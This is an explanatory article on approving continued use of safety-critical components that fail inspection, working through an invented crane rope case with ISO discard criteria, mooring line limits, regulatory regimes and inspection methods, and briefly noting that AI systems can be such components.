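# Approving the continued use of safety-critical components that fail inspection, from wire ropes and moorings to AI systems

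## What a deviation approval is

A deviation approval is formal permission to keep using a safety-critical component that has failed inspection, for a limited time and under recorded conditions. It is an exception to the rule that a component must come out of service when it fails inspection. Offshore oil companies, nuclear regulators, space agencies and lifting engineers all have some version of it, mostly under other names.

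Suppose a crane hoists on a 40 mm steel wire rope of the 6×36 class, which has six strands of about 36 wires each around a steel core. The rope winds onto its drum in a single layer. With one lift left in the job, an inspector finds more damage to the rope than the limits allow. The operator, meaning the company that runs the crane, can stop and fit a new rope. It may be able to keep the crane on lighter work. It can also apply for a deviation that covers the one lift. Or the crew can make the lift without reporting it.

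The law may rule out a deviation. In Great Britain, Regulation 10 (*Reports and defects*) of the Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations forbids an employer to use equipment after an examiner has reported a dangerous defect, until the defect is fixed. So if the inspector judges the rope dangerous today, no manager in a British firm can sign a deviation for the last lift. For lesser defects, the examiner's report sets a time limit, and the employer must fix the defect within it or stop using the equipment, according to *Thorough examinations and inspections of lifting equipment* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Similarly, NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021) allows the agency to relax its own requirements, but requires it to send any request about a federal, state or local safety regulation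 to the body responsible for that regulation.

### The terms

A safety-critical component is a part whose failure could cause a serious accident or remove a protection against one. A crane's hoist rope qualifies because the load falls if the rope breaks. A fire-water pump on an oil platform qualifies because it protects against fire, even though its failure does no harm until a fire starts. The British offshore definition, which HSE quotes, covers both cases and includes computer programs. NOPSEMA's *Operational Risk Assessment* (2025), guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, also counts safety-critical software. An AI system that controls dangerous plant, or monitors it for signs of danger, can therefore be a safety-critical component in the ordinary engineering sense. Whenever a developer or regulator sets safety requirements for an AI system in advance, the system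 may fail to meet one while people depend on it or want to release it. They must then decide whether to use or release it anyway, much as a crane's operator must decide whether to keep using a rope that fails inspection.

Acceptance criteria are the limits, set in advance, that a component must meet to be used. Setting them in advance matters because people waiting to finish a job are in a poor position to choose them. For the moorings of floating oil rigs, the American Petroleum Institute (API) used a 10 per cent loss of strength as its limit in *In-service Inspection of Mooring Hardware for Floating Structures* (2008), an edition now inactive.

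That 10 per cent is a share of the minimum breaking strength (MBS), the load that a new rope or chain is guaranteed to bear before breaking. In *Minimum Breaking (or Failure) Load*, the Lifting Equipment Engineers Association (LEEA), a trade body, counts equipment as having failed if it breaks or distorts so far that it releases the load.

The factor of safety is the breaking strength divided by the greatest load expected in use. According to LEEA's *Selection of the Wire Rope*, a lifting rope should in most cases carry no more than a fifth of its minimum breaking load, which is a factor of 5. A winch rated at 10 tonnes then needs a rope with a minimum breaking load of 50 tonnes. If that rope loses 15 per cent of its strength, it will hold 42.5 tonnes and the factor drops to 4.25. The winch will very probably still lift 10 tonnes, so it is easy to argue against a failed inspection.

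Normal conditions are the loads, surroundings and state of equipment that the acceptance criteria assume. For a crane rope, they would include a load within the crane's rating, a smooth lift and a drum in good order. NOPSEMA asks for an operational risk assessment (ORA), a study of the danger before work continues, when an operation falls outside these conditions in either of two ways. The first is that a component is below standard, such as a worn rope making an ordinary lift. The second is that the standard does not cover the situation, such as a sound rope lifting from a ship's deck in a heavier swell than the crane's designers allowed for. NOPSEMA also includes in the second group events that involve no equipment, such as a platform losing its supply service. The acceptance criteria still describe the danger from a worn rope, but passing inspection is little evidence that a rope is safe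 in too heavy a swell, because the limits were set for other loads.

Permission to depart from a limit does not excuse the operator from reducing the risk. In Britain and Australia the test is whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that no further reasonable step would reduce it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the meaning from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1m to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly would not. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the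 reduction in risk. If a spare rope is in the yard and takes half a day to fit, the risk of lifting with the old one is hardly ALARP. If the nearest spare is six weeks away by sea, waiting for it is a greater sacrifice but may still be required.

A deviation is a recorded, time-limited permission to use something that fails its acceptance criteria. Some standards define the word more narrowly. The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management, defines a *concession* as permission to use or release a product that does not conform, generally for a limited quantity or period and for a specific use. It defines a *deviation permit* as permission to depart from the specification before the product is made. The European Union Agency for Railways reproduces both definitions. (ISO replaced that edition in May 2026 with *Quality management* (2026), which modifies some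 definitions.) NASA also distinguishes its terms by timing. In *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010), a deviation releases a project from a requirement before the requirement comes under formal change control, and a waiver releases it afterwards. The crane rope would need a concession in ISO's terms and a waiver in NASA's, both of which are deviations in the general sense.

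### Repair, permanent change, deviation and carrying on

Four different things can happen after a rope fails inspection, and people confuse them partly because the old rope is still used for the lift in three of them.

A deviation approval allows a rope that has failed inspection to make a particular lift, by a set date and under stated restrictions. The rope still counts as failed, and the limit still applies to every other rope on the site. A repair changes the component instead. Riggers fit a new rope, and an inspector passes it against the same limit. A permanent change to the standard alters the limit. Engineers show that it is too strict for this type of rope on this type of drum, and whoever owns the standard rewrites it for all such ropes. An unrecorded decision to carry on changes neither the rope nor the limit, so from the ground it looks the same as a deviation. But no independent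 engineer has looked at the rope, nobody has added a compensating measure (a temporary restriction or protection that makes up for the damage), and nobody has set a date on which the use must stop.

Whether something is a deviation or a permanent change depends on what the operator intends. An offshore operator in Australia must run its platform within an accepted safety case, the document that shows the regulator, NOPSEMA, how the operator controls major accidents. If the operator does not intend to restore an impaired item within a reasonable and relatively short time, NOPSEMA treats this as a change to the safety case, which the operator must revise and resubmit. A regulator can check a validity period, after which the deviation lapses unless someone reassesses it, more easily than it can check the operator's intentions.

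Approving a deviation takes more than completing paperwork. NOPSEMA warns that an operational risk assessment (ORA) is not a way to justify an earlier decision to continue, and that shutdown must remain a possible outcome. If a supervisor fills in a form after deciding to lift, the form records that decision but is not a meaningful approval.

### Why allow deviations at all

Stopping can be dangerous. The clearest examples come from nuclear power, where the operating licence contains technical specifications, which are detailed limits on how the plant may run. In *More About Notices of Enforcement Discretion*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes cases in which obeying a limit would force an unnecessary transient, an abrupt change in the state of the plant. NRC staff may then choose not to enforce the limit. The agency also describes cases at uranium enrichment plants in which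 a safety feature has degraded, and the required shutdown would put the plant in a condition where it might need that feature. A crane with a load already in the air is in a somewhat similar position. The invented crane is standing idle, so its operator can't use this argument unless the last lift would itself remove a danger.

The other main argument is that general criteria don't account for the circumstances of each case. API explains that its mooring limit ignores the individual rig's circumstances because, if inspectors had to consider design margins, analysis software and location, the discard criterion would become "a moving target" and no industry standard would be possible. API therefore uses one limit for inspection and keeps the design check separate. An owner whose check shows plenty of spare strength can submit the calculations to "the appropriate authority" and ask for an exception.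 Conversely, if the design check comes out badly, API wants engineers to reconsider a component that has passed inspection.

API gives two examples of exceptions made on different grounds. In one, inspectors found too many loose studs (the crossbars inside the links) in a drilling rig's chain. Engineers broke samples from the worst stretch and found that they kept more than 90 per cent of MBS, and a fatigue analysis that allowed for the loose studs showed enough life left. The chain had failed inspection on a visible sign of weakness, but direct measurement showed that its strength was still within the limit. In the other example, a mooring component had lost 15 per cent of its strength. The owner kept it in service because the factors of safety were twice what the operation required. Even if that calculation used the undamaged strength, the component still had 1.7 times the requirement.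 API picked these two successes as illustrations and gives no count of refusals or of exceptions that ended badly, so the examples show that exceptions are possible and can be sensible, but are little evidence of how often they are sensible.

A formal approval process may also encourage candour. Under NASA policy, every requirement applies unless someone formally grants relief, and asking for relief is "both an expected and accepted part" of arriving at proper requirements. If engineers can ask without disgrace, fewer of them have reason to deviate without telling anyone, and the owner of a rule learns where it fits badly. This argument seems right, but it assumes that some requests are refused.

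The first objection is that the spare strength is meant for things the calculation leaves out. LEEA's *Factor of safety (FOS)* lists wear, impact, dynamic loading and accidental overload among its purposes, and says this contingency "must never be purposely eroded". On this view, an operator who argues that the rope is still four times as strong as the load is using up that reserve. The objection mostly doesn't apply to API's second example, because the owner gave up only strength above the required factor. A crane rope working at exactly 5 has no such surplus, so any real loss of strength reduces the contingency. LEEA does let a competent person vary the figure of 5 for specific circumstances, so its position is less absolute than it sounds, but whoever wants a lower figure has to justify it.

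Exceptions also make people less likely to treat the limit as binding. By 1993 the NRC was worried that power companies would come to treat its leniency as a "routine substitute for compliance", or as a way to avoid applying for a licence amendment. NRC (1993) told its staff to normally take enforcement action over any violation that had led to a request for leniency, even where the agency had agreed not to enforce the limit itself. This avoids a needless shutdown while still holding the company responsible for the neglect behind the request. Deviations also interact. NOPSEMA points out that the precautions supporting one may rely on equipment that later fails, so a platform manager has to know about all current deviations together.

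These points help separate strong requests for deviations from weak ones, but they don't justify banning deviations altogether. A request is strong when stopping would create a danger of its own, or when someone has directly measured what the inspection limit only estimates. It is weak when its only grounds are that the margin is large and the job is nearly done. On the facts so far, the crane operator has few other grounds.

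### Who takes part

The competent person is the qualified inspector who judges the component's condition. HSE allows this person to work for the operator if they are independent enough to report "without fear or favour", but they should not also do the routine maintenance, because they would be checking their own work. Regulation 10 requires the examiner to tell the employer at once about a dangerous defect, and to send the enforcing authority a copy of the report if there is an existing or imminent risk of serious injury. The trade uses the term "competent person" loosely, and Winter notes in *The lexicon of lifting* that a site can have several, each with different duties.

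The operator is responsible for the problem and usually wants the lift to go ahead. Offshore, its senior person on the platform is the installation manager. Under NOPSEMA's scheme, the manager has the power and the duty to shut down immediately, before any assessment, if the safety case does not adequately cover the added risk.

The technical authority, the engineer responsible for a type of equipment, reviews deviations independently of operations, as a check on the operator's interest in finishing the job. NASA adopted the role after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* traces it to the accident board's call for an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements and for all waivers to them. The role's power varies. At NASA, the technical authority approves the request on technical grounds, and a manager must then separately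 accept the added risk and answer for the outcome. In the arrangement NOPSEMA describes as typical, technical authorities may lead, review and endorse an assessment, but the installation manager or operations management gives the approval. NASA's arrangement is safer on paper, because a technical authority who can withhold approval can stop the job, while one who can only endorse may have to persuade managers to stop it.

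The regulator accepts the safety case, receives reports of serious defects and can prosecute, but it decides on individual exceptions only in some regimes, such as the NRC's. Where human safety is at stake, NASA's procedure also requires the request to include formal agreement from the people who will bear the risk, or from someone who speaks for them. For the crane, those people are the driver and the crew who guide the load.

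## Deciding that a rope or mooring line has failed inspection

Before anyone can ask for a deviation, an inspector has to find that the component has failed inspection. For a crane rope, this mostly means counting broken wires, measuring the diameter and comparing the results with published limits. Some mooring limits instead refer to remaining strength, which inspectors can seldom measure directly.

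### How a wire rope is built and how it deteriorates

The crane's rope has six strands of twisted wires, wound in a spiral around a core that is a smaller steel rope. Each strand makes one full turn in about six rope diameters, or 240 mm on this 40 mm rope. Whenever the rope bends over a sheave (a grooved pulley) or winds onto the drum, its wires and strands rub against one another.

Repeated bending eventually breaks a rope's wires through fatigue. In a six-strand rope on steel sheaves, the breaks usually occur on the outside of the strands, where an inspector can see them. They appear only after some use, then become more frequent. The rope also gets thinner as sheaves and grit wear down the outer wires and friction wears the inner ones, and the core may begin to give way. Corrosion removes steel and roughens the wires, so fatigue cracks start more easily. Careless handling can kink a rope,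 and a sheave groove that is too tight can squeeze the outer strands loose from the core.

ISO's *Cranes — Wire ropes — Care and maintenance, inspection and discard* (ISO 4309, 2017) sets limits for each of these. These limits apply only where the makers of the crane and the rope have given no instructions, so the inspector starts with the crane's manual. The 2017 edition is still in force, though ISO, which confirmed it in 2023, has since marked it for revision. That work began on 23 April 2026, according to *Cranes*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. A committee draft, an early version on which national standards bodies comment, went to ballot on 30 June.

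The standard has two levels of inspection. Each day someone, who may be a trained crane driver, looks over the length of rope that will be used that day. At longer intervals the competent person examines the whole rope, taking most care over the ends and the parts that run through sheaves. The rope also needs this fuller inspection after any incident that might have damaged it, and after the crane has been out of use for more than three months. The competent person then decides whether the rope can stay in service until a stated next inspection or must be removed, either immediately or by a set date.

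### Broken wires

The inspector finds the worst part of the rope and counts the visible broken wires over lengths of six and 30 rope diameters, which are 240 mm and 1.2 m on the crane's rope. The shorter length shows whether breaks are crowded together, and the longer one shows damage spread along the rope. The total for the whole rope matters less because friction between the wires lets a broken wire carry load again some distance from the break.

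The number of broken wires at which a rope is discarded depends on how many load-bearing wires its outer strands contain. For a 6×36 rope in ordinary lay, the limit is nine broken wires over a length of six rope diameters, or 18 over 30 diameters. In ordinary lay, the wires twist one way within each strand and the strands twist the other way around the rope. In Lang lay, where both twist the same way, the limits are four and nine.

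The figures are also limited to hoists in classes M1 to M4, the lighter half of ISO's scale of duty, and hoists whose class is unknown. On a hoist known to be in classes M5 to M8, the inspector may double them. ISO does not explain why, but it may be because designers usually give hard-worked hoists a larger factor of safety. The invented crane has a class M4 hoist and a rope in ordinary lay, so its limits are nine and 18.

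It also has steel sheaves. If all its sheaves were plastic, ISO would give no discard criteria for a rope on a single-layer drum, because many wires would break inside the rope before any damage was visible.

A rope can fail with fewer breaks, depending on where they are. Two breaks in the valleys between strands, within one turn of a strand, require discard because the core is probably no longer fully supporting the strands. Two breaks at an end fitting also count as failure, although riggers can sometimes cut off the damaged end and refit the rope. Where the rope does not wind on and off the drum, a cluster of breaks in one or two neighbouring strands may justify discard even if the total is below the normal limit.

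Ordinary maintenance can also make the count too low. A fitter may snap off a protruding wire so that it doesn't damage its neighbours. The missing wire still counts as broken, but the inspector may not know about it unless the fitter recorded where it was.

### Loss of diameter

The inspector measures the rope twice at the same point, at right angles, and takes the average. The loss of diameter is then:

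loss (%) = (reference diameter − measured diameter) ÷ nominal diameter × 100

The nominal diameter is the size people order the rope by, here 40 mm. The reference diameter is the rope's measured diameter just after it was run in, taken on a part that does not bend. The two differ because new ropes are usually a little oversize. The crane's rope had a reference diameter of 41.2 mm and now measures 38.5 mm, so it has lost 2.7 mm, or 6.75 per cent of its nominal diameter.

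ISO converts this loss into a severity rating, which expresses how far the damage has gone towards its discard criterion. For a six-strand rope with a steel core, the rating rises in steps, and the second column shows what each step means for this rope.

| Loss of diameter | Measured diameter of the crane's rope | Severity rating |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3.5% | Over 39.8 mm | 0% |
| 3.5% to under 4.5% | Over 39.4 mm, up to 39.8 mm | 20% |
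| 4.5% to under 5.5% | Over 39.0 mm, up to 39.4 mm | 40% |
| 5.5% to under 6.5% | Over 38.6 mm, up to 39.0 mm | 60% |
| 6.5% to under 7.5% | Over 38.2 mm, up to 38.6 mm | 80% |
| 7.5% or more | 38.2 mm or less | 100% (discard) |

The rope therefore rates 80 per cent, which the standard calls "very high". It still passes this test, with 0.3 mm to spare.

The result depends heavily on the reference diameter. If nobody had measured the rope after running it in and the inspector had used the nominal 40 mm instead, the same rope would have shown a loss of 3.75 per cent and a rating of 20 per cent. Rust can also distort the measurement, because corrosion products that build up inside a rope can make it swell. A rope that is wearing outside and rusting inside might measure close to its original size. The standard therefore treats an increase in diameter as a warning too, and an increase of 5 per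 cent in a steel-core rope calls for an investigation.

These steps apply only when the rope has lost diameter fairly evenly along its length. If the rope is obviously thinner in one place because its core has failed there, it must come out of service whatever the percentage. The steps also don't apply to rope in the crossover zones of a drum that holds several layers, where one turn crushes another. Inspectors judge the rope there by broken wires and deformation.

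### Corrosion, deformation and other damage

Corrosion is harder to rate, and the ISO standard is not quite consistent about it. Surface rust that wipes off is rated at zero, while heavy pitting with slack wires requires discard. Wires that are rough to the touch are rated at 60 per cent in the main table but at 20 per cent in the guide photographs. An inspector could defend either figure for some ropes, and the 40-point difference would often decide whether the rope passes once corrosion is added to other damage.

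Several other kinds of damage end a rope's use without any adding up. The standard requires discard if:

- a complete strand has broken
- the strands have sprung outwards into a basket shape, or the core or a strand sticks out
- wires stick out in loops
- the rope has a kink, meaning a loop that someone has pulled tight
- a part that runs over a sheave has a severe bend
- exceptional heat has discoloured the wires or driven off the grease
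- an electric arc has damaged two or more neighbouring wires
- a part that runs over a sheave or onto the drum has become wavy, with a gap of at least a tenth of the rope's diameter under a straight edge (4 mm on the crane's rope).

If a rope has a basket deformation or a protruding strand, riggers may cut out the bad section and keep using the rest if it is sound. Otherwise the rope has to be discarded. A badly kinked rope may keep only a small part of its strength, and counting broken wires would not reveal the loss. The inspector finds none of these defects in the hypothetical crane's rope, and no corrosion severe enough to rate.

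### Adding the damage together

The crane's rope has three broken wires in its worst 240 mm, where the limit is nine, so its severity rating is 33 per cent. The breaks are on the outside of different strands, away from the end fittings, and the surrounding 1.2 m has fewer than the limit of 18. The rope has passed the wire test easily and the diameter test narrowly.

The inspector has not finished, however. ISO requires the competent person to consider the combined effect of different kinds of damage at the same position. Annex G describes one way to do it, which is to rate each kind of damage separately and add the ratings. The three broken wires are where the rope measures 38.5 mm, so the sum is:

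80% (diameter) + 33% (broken wires) = 113%

The total is over 100 per cent, so the rope fails. If the broken wires had been 20 metres from the thin part, the inspector would not have added the two figures. One of the standard's own examples also fails on the combined total. A 22 mm rotation-resistant rope, a type built to keep the load from spinning, rates 50 per cent for one broken wire and 60 per cent for lost diameter. It passes each test separately, but the ratings add up to 110 per cent, so the standard marks it for discard.

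Annex G is informative, meaning that users need not follow it. The competent person must assess the combined effect but may use another equally acceptable method based on experience with similar ropes and cranes. In the invented case, someone who wants the lift to go ahead could therefore propose a more lenient method after seeing the 113 per cent, and the operator would be choosing its acceptance criteria to suit the result. If the operator's written procedures had already adopted Annex G before the inspection, with 100 per cent as the limit, the rope has failed, and recalculating by another method does not change that.

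One fair criticism of the method is that adding the ratings treats 40 per cent from each of two causes as equal to 80 per cent from one, although the annex considers the evenly shared damage less serious. Another is that the steps in the diameter table make the result sensitive to small measurement errors. If the inspector had read 38.7 mm instead of 38.5 mm, the diameter rating would have dropped to 60 per cent and the total to 93 per cent, so the rope would have passed. With the original reading but on a class M5 hoist, the three broken wires would have counted for 17 per cent and the total would have been 97 per cent.

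These criticisms are reasons to measure carefully and repeat the measurements, but the rope is near the end of its life on any interpretation of the standard. If the wire rating were rounded down to 20 per cent, the total would still be 100 per cent. Annex G also advises considering discard for a rope rated at 80 per cent on diameter, even if it has no broken wires, when the loss comes mainly from external wear.

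### Why 113 per cent is not a measure of strength

The figure of 113 per cent adds fractions of two different limits, neither of which is a stated loss of strength, so it doesn't mean that the rope is 13 per cent too weak.

The three broken wires are about 1.4 per cent of the 216 wires in the outer strands. If they were the only damage, the rope would have lost very little strength where they broke. But once fatigue has broken three wires, others that have bent just as often may be close to breaking.

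The lost diameter is harder to interpret. The circle enclosing the rope has about 13 per cent less area than when the rope was new. The rope may still have nearly all its steel if the strands have mostly settled more tightly around the core, but it has lost load-bearing steel if sheaves have worn away the outer wires. The worst possibility is that the core is breaking up. Polish Register of Shipping's *Wire Ropes for Lifting Appliances* (2022), guidance from a body that surveys ships and their equipment, warns that core decay may barely show from outside and still cause a high loss of strength.

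Two ropes rated at 113 per cent could have quite different breaking strengths, and a rope rated at 120 per cent could be stronger than either. The rating is useful for deciding when to stop using a rope because it depends on things an inspector can see and measure on site. An engineer who wants to know whether the rope will hold one more load needs other evidence.

### Limits for mooring lines

Mooring standards come closer to stating a strength limit. API's *In-Service Inspection of Mooring Hardware for Floating Drilling Units* (2008), for example, uses a 10 per cent loss of minimum breaking strength (MBS). By then, the industry had used that figure for more than 20 years, with what API called "generally satisfactory results". One catalogue marks the 2008 edition inactive, but another lists it as current and records that API reconfirmed it in June 2025.

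An inspector still cannot measure a 10 per cent loss directly on a chain. ABS Consulting's *Study on Mooring System Integrity Management for Floating Structures* (2015), written for the US offshore safety regulator, describes how the API inspection works. Inspectors look over all of a drilling rig's chain and measure it every 100 feet, partly with gauges that only a sound link will fit. API sets definite discard criteria for some defects, such as cracks in chain and broken wires in rope, and refers others to the manufacturer. These criteria are meant to catch a 10 per cent loss, which inspectors mostly judge from visible signs.

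Tanker operators use a lower threshold. *Guidance on Line Management Plans* (2019), from the tanker owners' association INTERTANKO, tells operators to retire a line when its remaining strength reaches 75 per cent of the ship design minimum breaking load, which is the line strength that the ship's mooring system was designed around. The guidance draws on the fourth edition of the oil industry's *Mooring Equipment Guidelines*.

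A mooring line reaches the limit when its strength falls to 75 per cent of the ship design minimum breaking load. A new line must have between 100 and 105 per cent of that load, so the strongest permitted line can lose about 29 per cent of its strength before it reaches the limit. Mooring tails, the short stretchy lengths at the end of some lines, start at 125 to 130 per cent because they wear faster, so they can lose 40 per cent or slightly more.

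A line that had lost 15 per cent of its strength would therefore fail API's limit and pass the tanker one. The tanker limit isn't necessarily careless, because a tanker's lines hold it at a berth and INTERTANKO wants at least two spares on board, whereas a rig's moorings may have to hold it through a storm in open water. A percentage limit means little unless it is clear what it is a percentage of and what the line has to do.

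The usual way to measure a line's remaining strength is to break it, so a tested line can't return to service. INTERTANKO therefore has operators combine destructive tests with records of mooring hours and visual examination, and adjust the expected service life as results come in. It also sets age limits of ten years for mooring wires and two years for tails, regardless of how they look. These limits are crude, but they apply even when an inspection misses damage.

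Limits can change as people copy them, as they did in the same guidance. Its summary of the ISO criteria for steel wire gives every rope the same limits: more than four broken wires over six rope diameters, more than eight over 30, or a 10 per cent loss of diameter. In the 2017 standard, the broken-wire limits vary with the rope's construction, and the 10 per cent diameter limit applies only to ropes with a fibre core. The summary also leaves out the combined assessment. If the operator of the invented crane had copied the summary into its procedures, the rope would have passed.

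Since 1 January 2024, the amended international convention on safety at sea (SOLAS) has also required all ships to inspect their mooring lines and keep them "in a suitable condition for their intended purposes", according to Lloyd's Register, which surveys and certifies ships. The International Maritime Organization explains how to comply in a circular, MSC.1/Circ.1620. *Ships in operation*, guidance from DNV, another certifier, says the circular also covers ships that were already in service. Their owners need procedures for identifying each line, inspecting it periodically and replacing it when necessary. The SOLAS sentence contains no percentage, so a ship's owner needs a numerical limit from another source, such as the line's manufacturer or the tanker guidelines.

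| Source | What the inspector judges | When the component fails |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, crane ropes | Visible damage, as a share of each discard criterion | At 100% on one criterion, or on the sum if the operator uses Annex G |
| API, rig moorings | Strength lost, as a share of the component's own MBS | After a loss of more than 10% |
| INTERTANKO, tanker lines | Strength left, as a share of what the ship's design requires | At 75% |
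| SOLAS, as Lloyd's Register quotes it | Fitness for the intended purpose | No figure in the regulation |

### What inspectors miss

All these limits depend on finding the damage. Inspection is most dependable on surfaces that people can reach, clean and look at in air, but much of the damage is elsewhere.

Wires can break inside a rope while the outside looks undamaged. ISO reports that magnetic tests have found extensive internal breaks in ropes with no visible broken wires. This is a particular problem with rotation-resistant ropes, where most breaks may be internal. According to the standard, people who took discarded ropes apart have occasionally found worse damage than routine inspections had suggested, and in some cases the rope was about to break. An inspector can twist a slack rope open with clamps to look inside, but this works only on some ropes and can damage them.

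Damage can be even harder to see in fibre ropes. On 2 March 2015 a mooring line broke on *Zarga*, a liquefied gas carrier berthing at Milford Haven in Wales, and seriously injured a deck officer. The line was made of high-modulus polyethylene, a very strong plastic fibre, inside a close-fitting jacket. It failed at 24 tons, although its minimum breaking load was 137 tons, according to slides published by OCIMF, an oil companies' marine safety forum. Repeated compression along the rope had kinked and weakened the fibres. The ship's deck rollers probably made this worse, since MAIB (2016), the bulletin of Britain's marine accident investigators, found that they were smaller than the rope maker's minimum. MAIB's *Second safety warning issued after mooring line failure on board LNG tanker* notes that the jacket made it impossible to inspect the core by eye.

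Flegg (2018), in *MAIB investigation*, cited a users' group report on other failures, between 2007 and 2011, of the kind of fibre rope that failed on *Zarga*. Half of the ropes had failed at 16 per cent of their breaking load or less, and one had been in use for only 62 hours. About 99 per cent had a jacketed construction, but we can't tell whether jackets make failure more likely without knowing how many ropes in use were jacketed. The figures show that a retirement limit of 75 per cent gives little protection if a line can fall far below it with no visible change.

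Fatigue cracks in chain are hard to find because they most often start on the inner curve at the end of a link, where the next link covers the steel. ABS Consulting concluded in 2015 that in-service inspection was good at finding heavy corrosion and wear, but poor at finding fatigue cracks in chain or broken wires inside ropes. It found no workable way to inspect chain below the seabed or to detect internal damage in synthetic rope. Divers and underwater vehicles mostly inspect by sight, and cleaning off marine growth to expose the steel may speed up corrosion. In several cases, an inspection found that an entire mooring line had already broken at some unknown time.

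On 21 March 2004 a mooring line parted on the cargo ship *Dart 8* in the Thames and injured the bosun. MAIB's *Parting of mooring line on ro-ro cargo vessel Dart 8* (2004) estimated that the rope's strength had fallen from 770 kN to 94.2 kN, about 12 per cent of the original. The rope was visibly and severely abraded, so anyone with the authority to take it off the ship could have rejected it by looking at it, without better instruments.

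The damage listed in an inspection report is a minimum, which matters to anyone considering a deviation. The inspector of the crane's rope found three broken wires, but the rope may have more.

### What magnetic testing adds

Magnetic rope testing can find some of the hidden damage in steel ropes. The operator runs the rope through a head that magnetises it, and sensors detect the magnetic field that leaks around broken wires, pits and other faults. The operator can also use the test to estimate how much steel the rope has lost. According to the Polish Register of Shipping, the test can run at up to 4 metres per second and works on ropes roughly 4 to 140 mm in diameter.

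ISO added limits for these tests in its 2017 edition. Broken wires may account for at most 6 per cent of the rope's steel cross-section over six diameters, or 10 per cent over 30 diameters. The total loss of steel, from wear and corrosion as well, may be at most 10 per cent over 30 diameters. To turn the 6 per cent limit into a number of wires, the inspector divides the permitted loss of area by the area of the thickest wire:

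maximum broken wires = 0.06 × A ÷ (π × δ² ÷ 4)

Here A is the cross-sectional area of the steel in the rope and δ is the diameter of its thickest wire. For a rotation-resistant rope with 240 mm² of steel and wires up to 1.45 mm thick, the standard gives a value of nine.

The same type of rope on a single-layer drum would fail a visual inspection at three broken wires. The visual limit is much lower because it has to allow for hidden breaks, whereas the magnetic limit covers breaks inside the rope as well as outside. Better evidence can therefore justify a higher limit, but it can also count against the rope, because the inspector must use the magnetic count in the combined assessment whenever it is higher than the visual count.

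Magnetic testing works only on magnetic steel, so it would not have helped on *Zarga*. It can miss a broken wire whose ends are still almost touching, and the test head often can't get close to the end fittings, where breaks are common. ISO calls for a visual inspection as well, and for a specialist to interpret the trace. According to ABS Consulting, the method had made little progress underwater by 2015, although it was already old technology in air.

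The test is most useful when the specialist can compare the results with a base trace, a recording made when the rope was new. Suppose nobody made one for the invented crane. A magnetic test now could still detect broken wires inside the rope and give a rough figure for lost steel, which would be closer to a measure of strength than the 113 per cent. Nobody has done that test yet, so the operator has no estimate of how much the failed rope can still hold.

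## Choosing between withdrawal, restricted use and a deviation

Suppose the operator's written procedures did adopt Annex G before the inspection, so the crane's rope has failed at 113 per cent. The operator can withdraw the rope, cut off the damaged length, restrict the rope to lighter loads, or apply for a deviation. It should consider these options in that order, because each relies more than the one before on an estimate of how strong the damaged rope still is.

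### Withdrawing the rope

The main argument for withdrawing a rope is that once riggers fit a new one, nobody needs to know how much the old one could have held. The arguments against withdrawal are mostly about cost and delay. The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), a trade body for offshore companies, held a seminar in 2024 on crane ropes, some of which cost $1 million to $2 million each. Even at that price, according to one comment in IMCA's *High-Value Wire Ropes in the New Offshore Environment* (2024), the rope costs nothing compared with a vessel waiting for a week. A 40 mm rope is far cheaper, so its price is an even weaker reason to keep it. A spare in the yard also shortens the delay, so an operator who has one has little case for a deviation.

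Some contractors replace ropes before they fail. IMCA lists six ways of looking after a rope: thorough examination, automatic replacement after a fixed period, non-destructive tests, breaking samples, estimating fatigue from the record of use, and studying retired ropes. It wants companies to use at least two of these for each rope. The contractor SBM examines its ropes every six months and replaces them every 30 months. A workshop group at the seminar warned that replacement by age alone can waste a good rope, or leave a bad one in use past its discard criteria. Inspecting the ropes as well deals with the second problem. IMCA's current guidance, *Recommended practice on wire rope integrity management for vessels* (2023), draws on ISO's 2017 rope standard, so these methods supplement the discard criteria rather than replace them.

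Changing a rope also has dangers. The first edition of IMCA's *Guidance on Wire Rope Integrity Management for Vessels in the Offshore Industry* (2008) warned that a rope can move suddenly and violently as it comes off a drum. The new rope then needs running in. Heerema, which operates large crane vessels, told the seminar that it winds a hoist rope on under tension, then lowers it three times with an empty hook and three times with a moderate load.

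A spare rope is not always as strong as its certified strength. Heerema had the manufacturer keep pieces of one new rope and break them at intervals. One piece broke at 5,021 kN at production, but another broke at only 4,066 kN two years later, about 80 per cent of the guaranteed minimum. Heerema attributed the loss to strain ageing, a slow change in the steel that makes wires more brittle. IMCA's 2008 guidance called for a thorough examination of any rope coming out of storage, but an inspector could not see this weakness. The operator of the invented crane should therefore ask how old its spare is and how the supplier stored it. The risk of ageing is little reason to prefer the failed rope, because its steel may have aged too.

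### Cutting off the damaged length

If the damage is near one end, riggers can cut off the damaged length and fit a new end connection. Offshore contractors also do this before a rope fails, to remove the part with the most fatigue or to move the places where one layer of rope crosses another on the drum. The remaining rope has to be long enough to leave some turns on the drum at full reach. The sound rope goes back to work under the ordinary limits, so no deviation is necessary. A test house can break the discarded piece to measure its strength.

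This option does not help the invented crane. Suppose the broken wires are halfway along the length that the last lift needs. Cutting there would leave the rope too short, and riggers cannot join the two pieces because the joint would have to run over the sheaves. If the broken wires had been near the hook, cutting them off would have left a rope that rated 80 per cent on diameter alone, which would have narrowly passed.

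Chain is easier to rejoin because there are special connecting links for it. However, API lists defective connecting links among the faults that cause most mooring failures, so each joint adds another part that could fail.

### Defects that rule out further use

Outside an emergency, some defects rule out both restricted use and a deviation. IMCA's 2008 guidance required discarding any rope with a fractured strand, without exception, and immediately discarding any rope with significant internal corrosion. In Great Britain, the law also rules out both options for any defect that the examiner reports as dangerous, until it is fixed.

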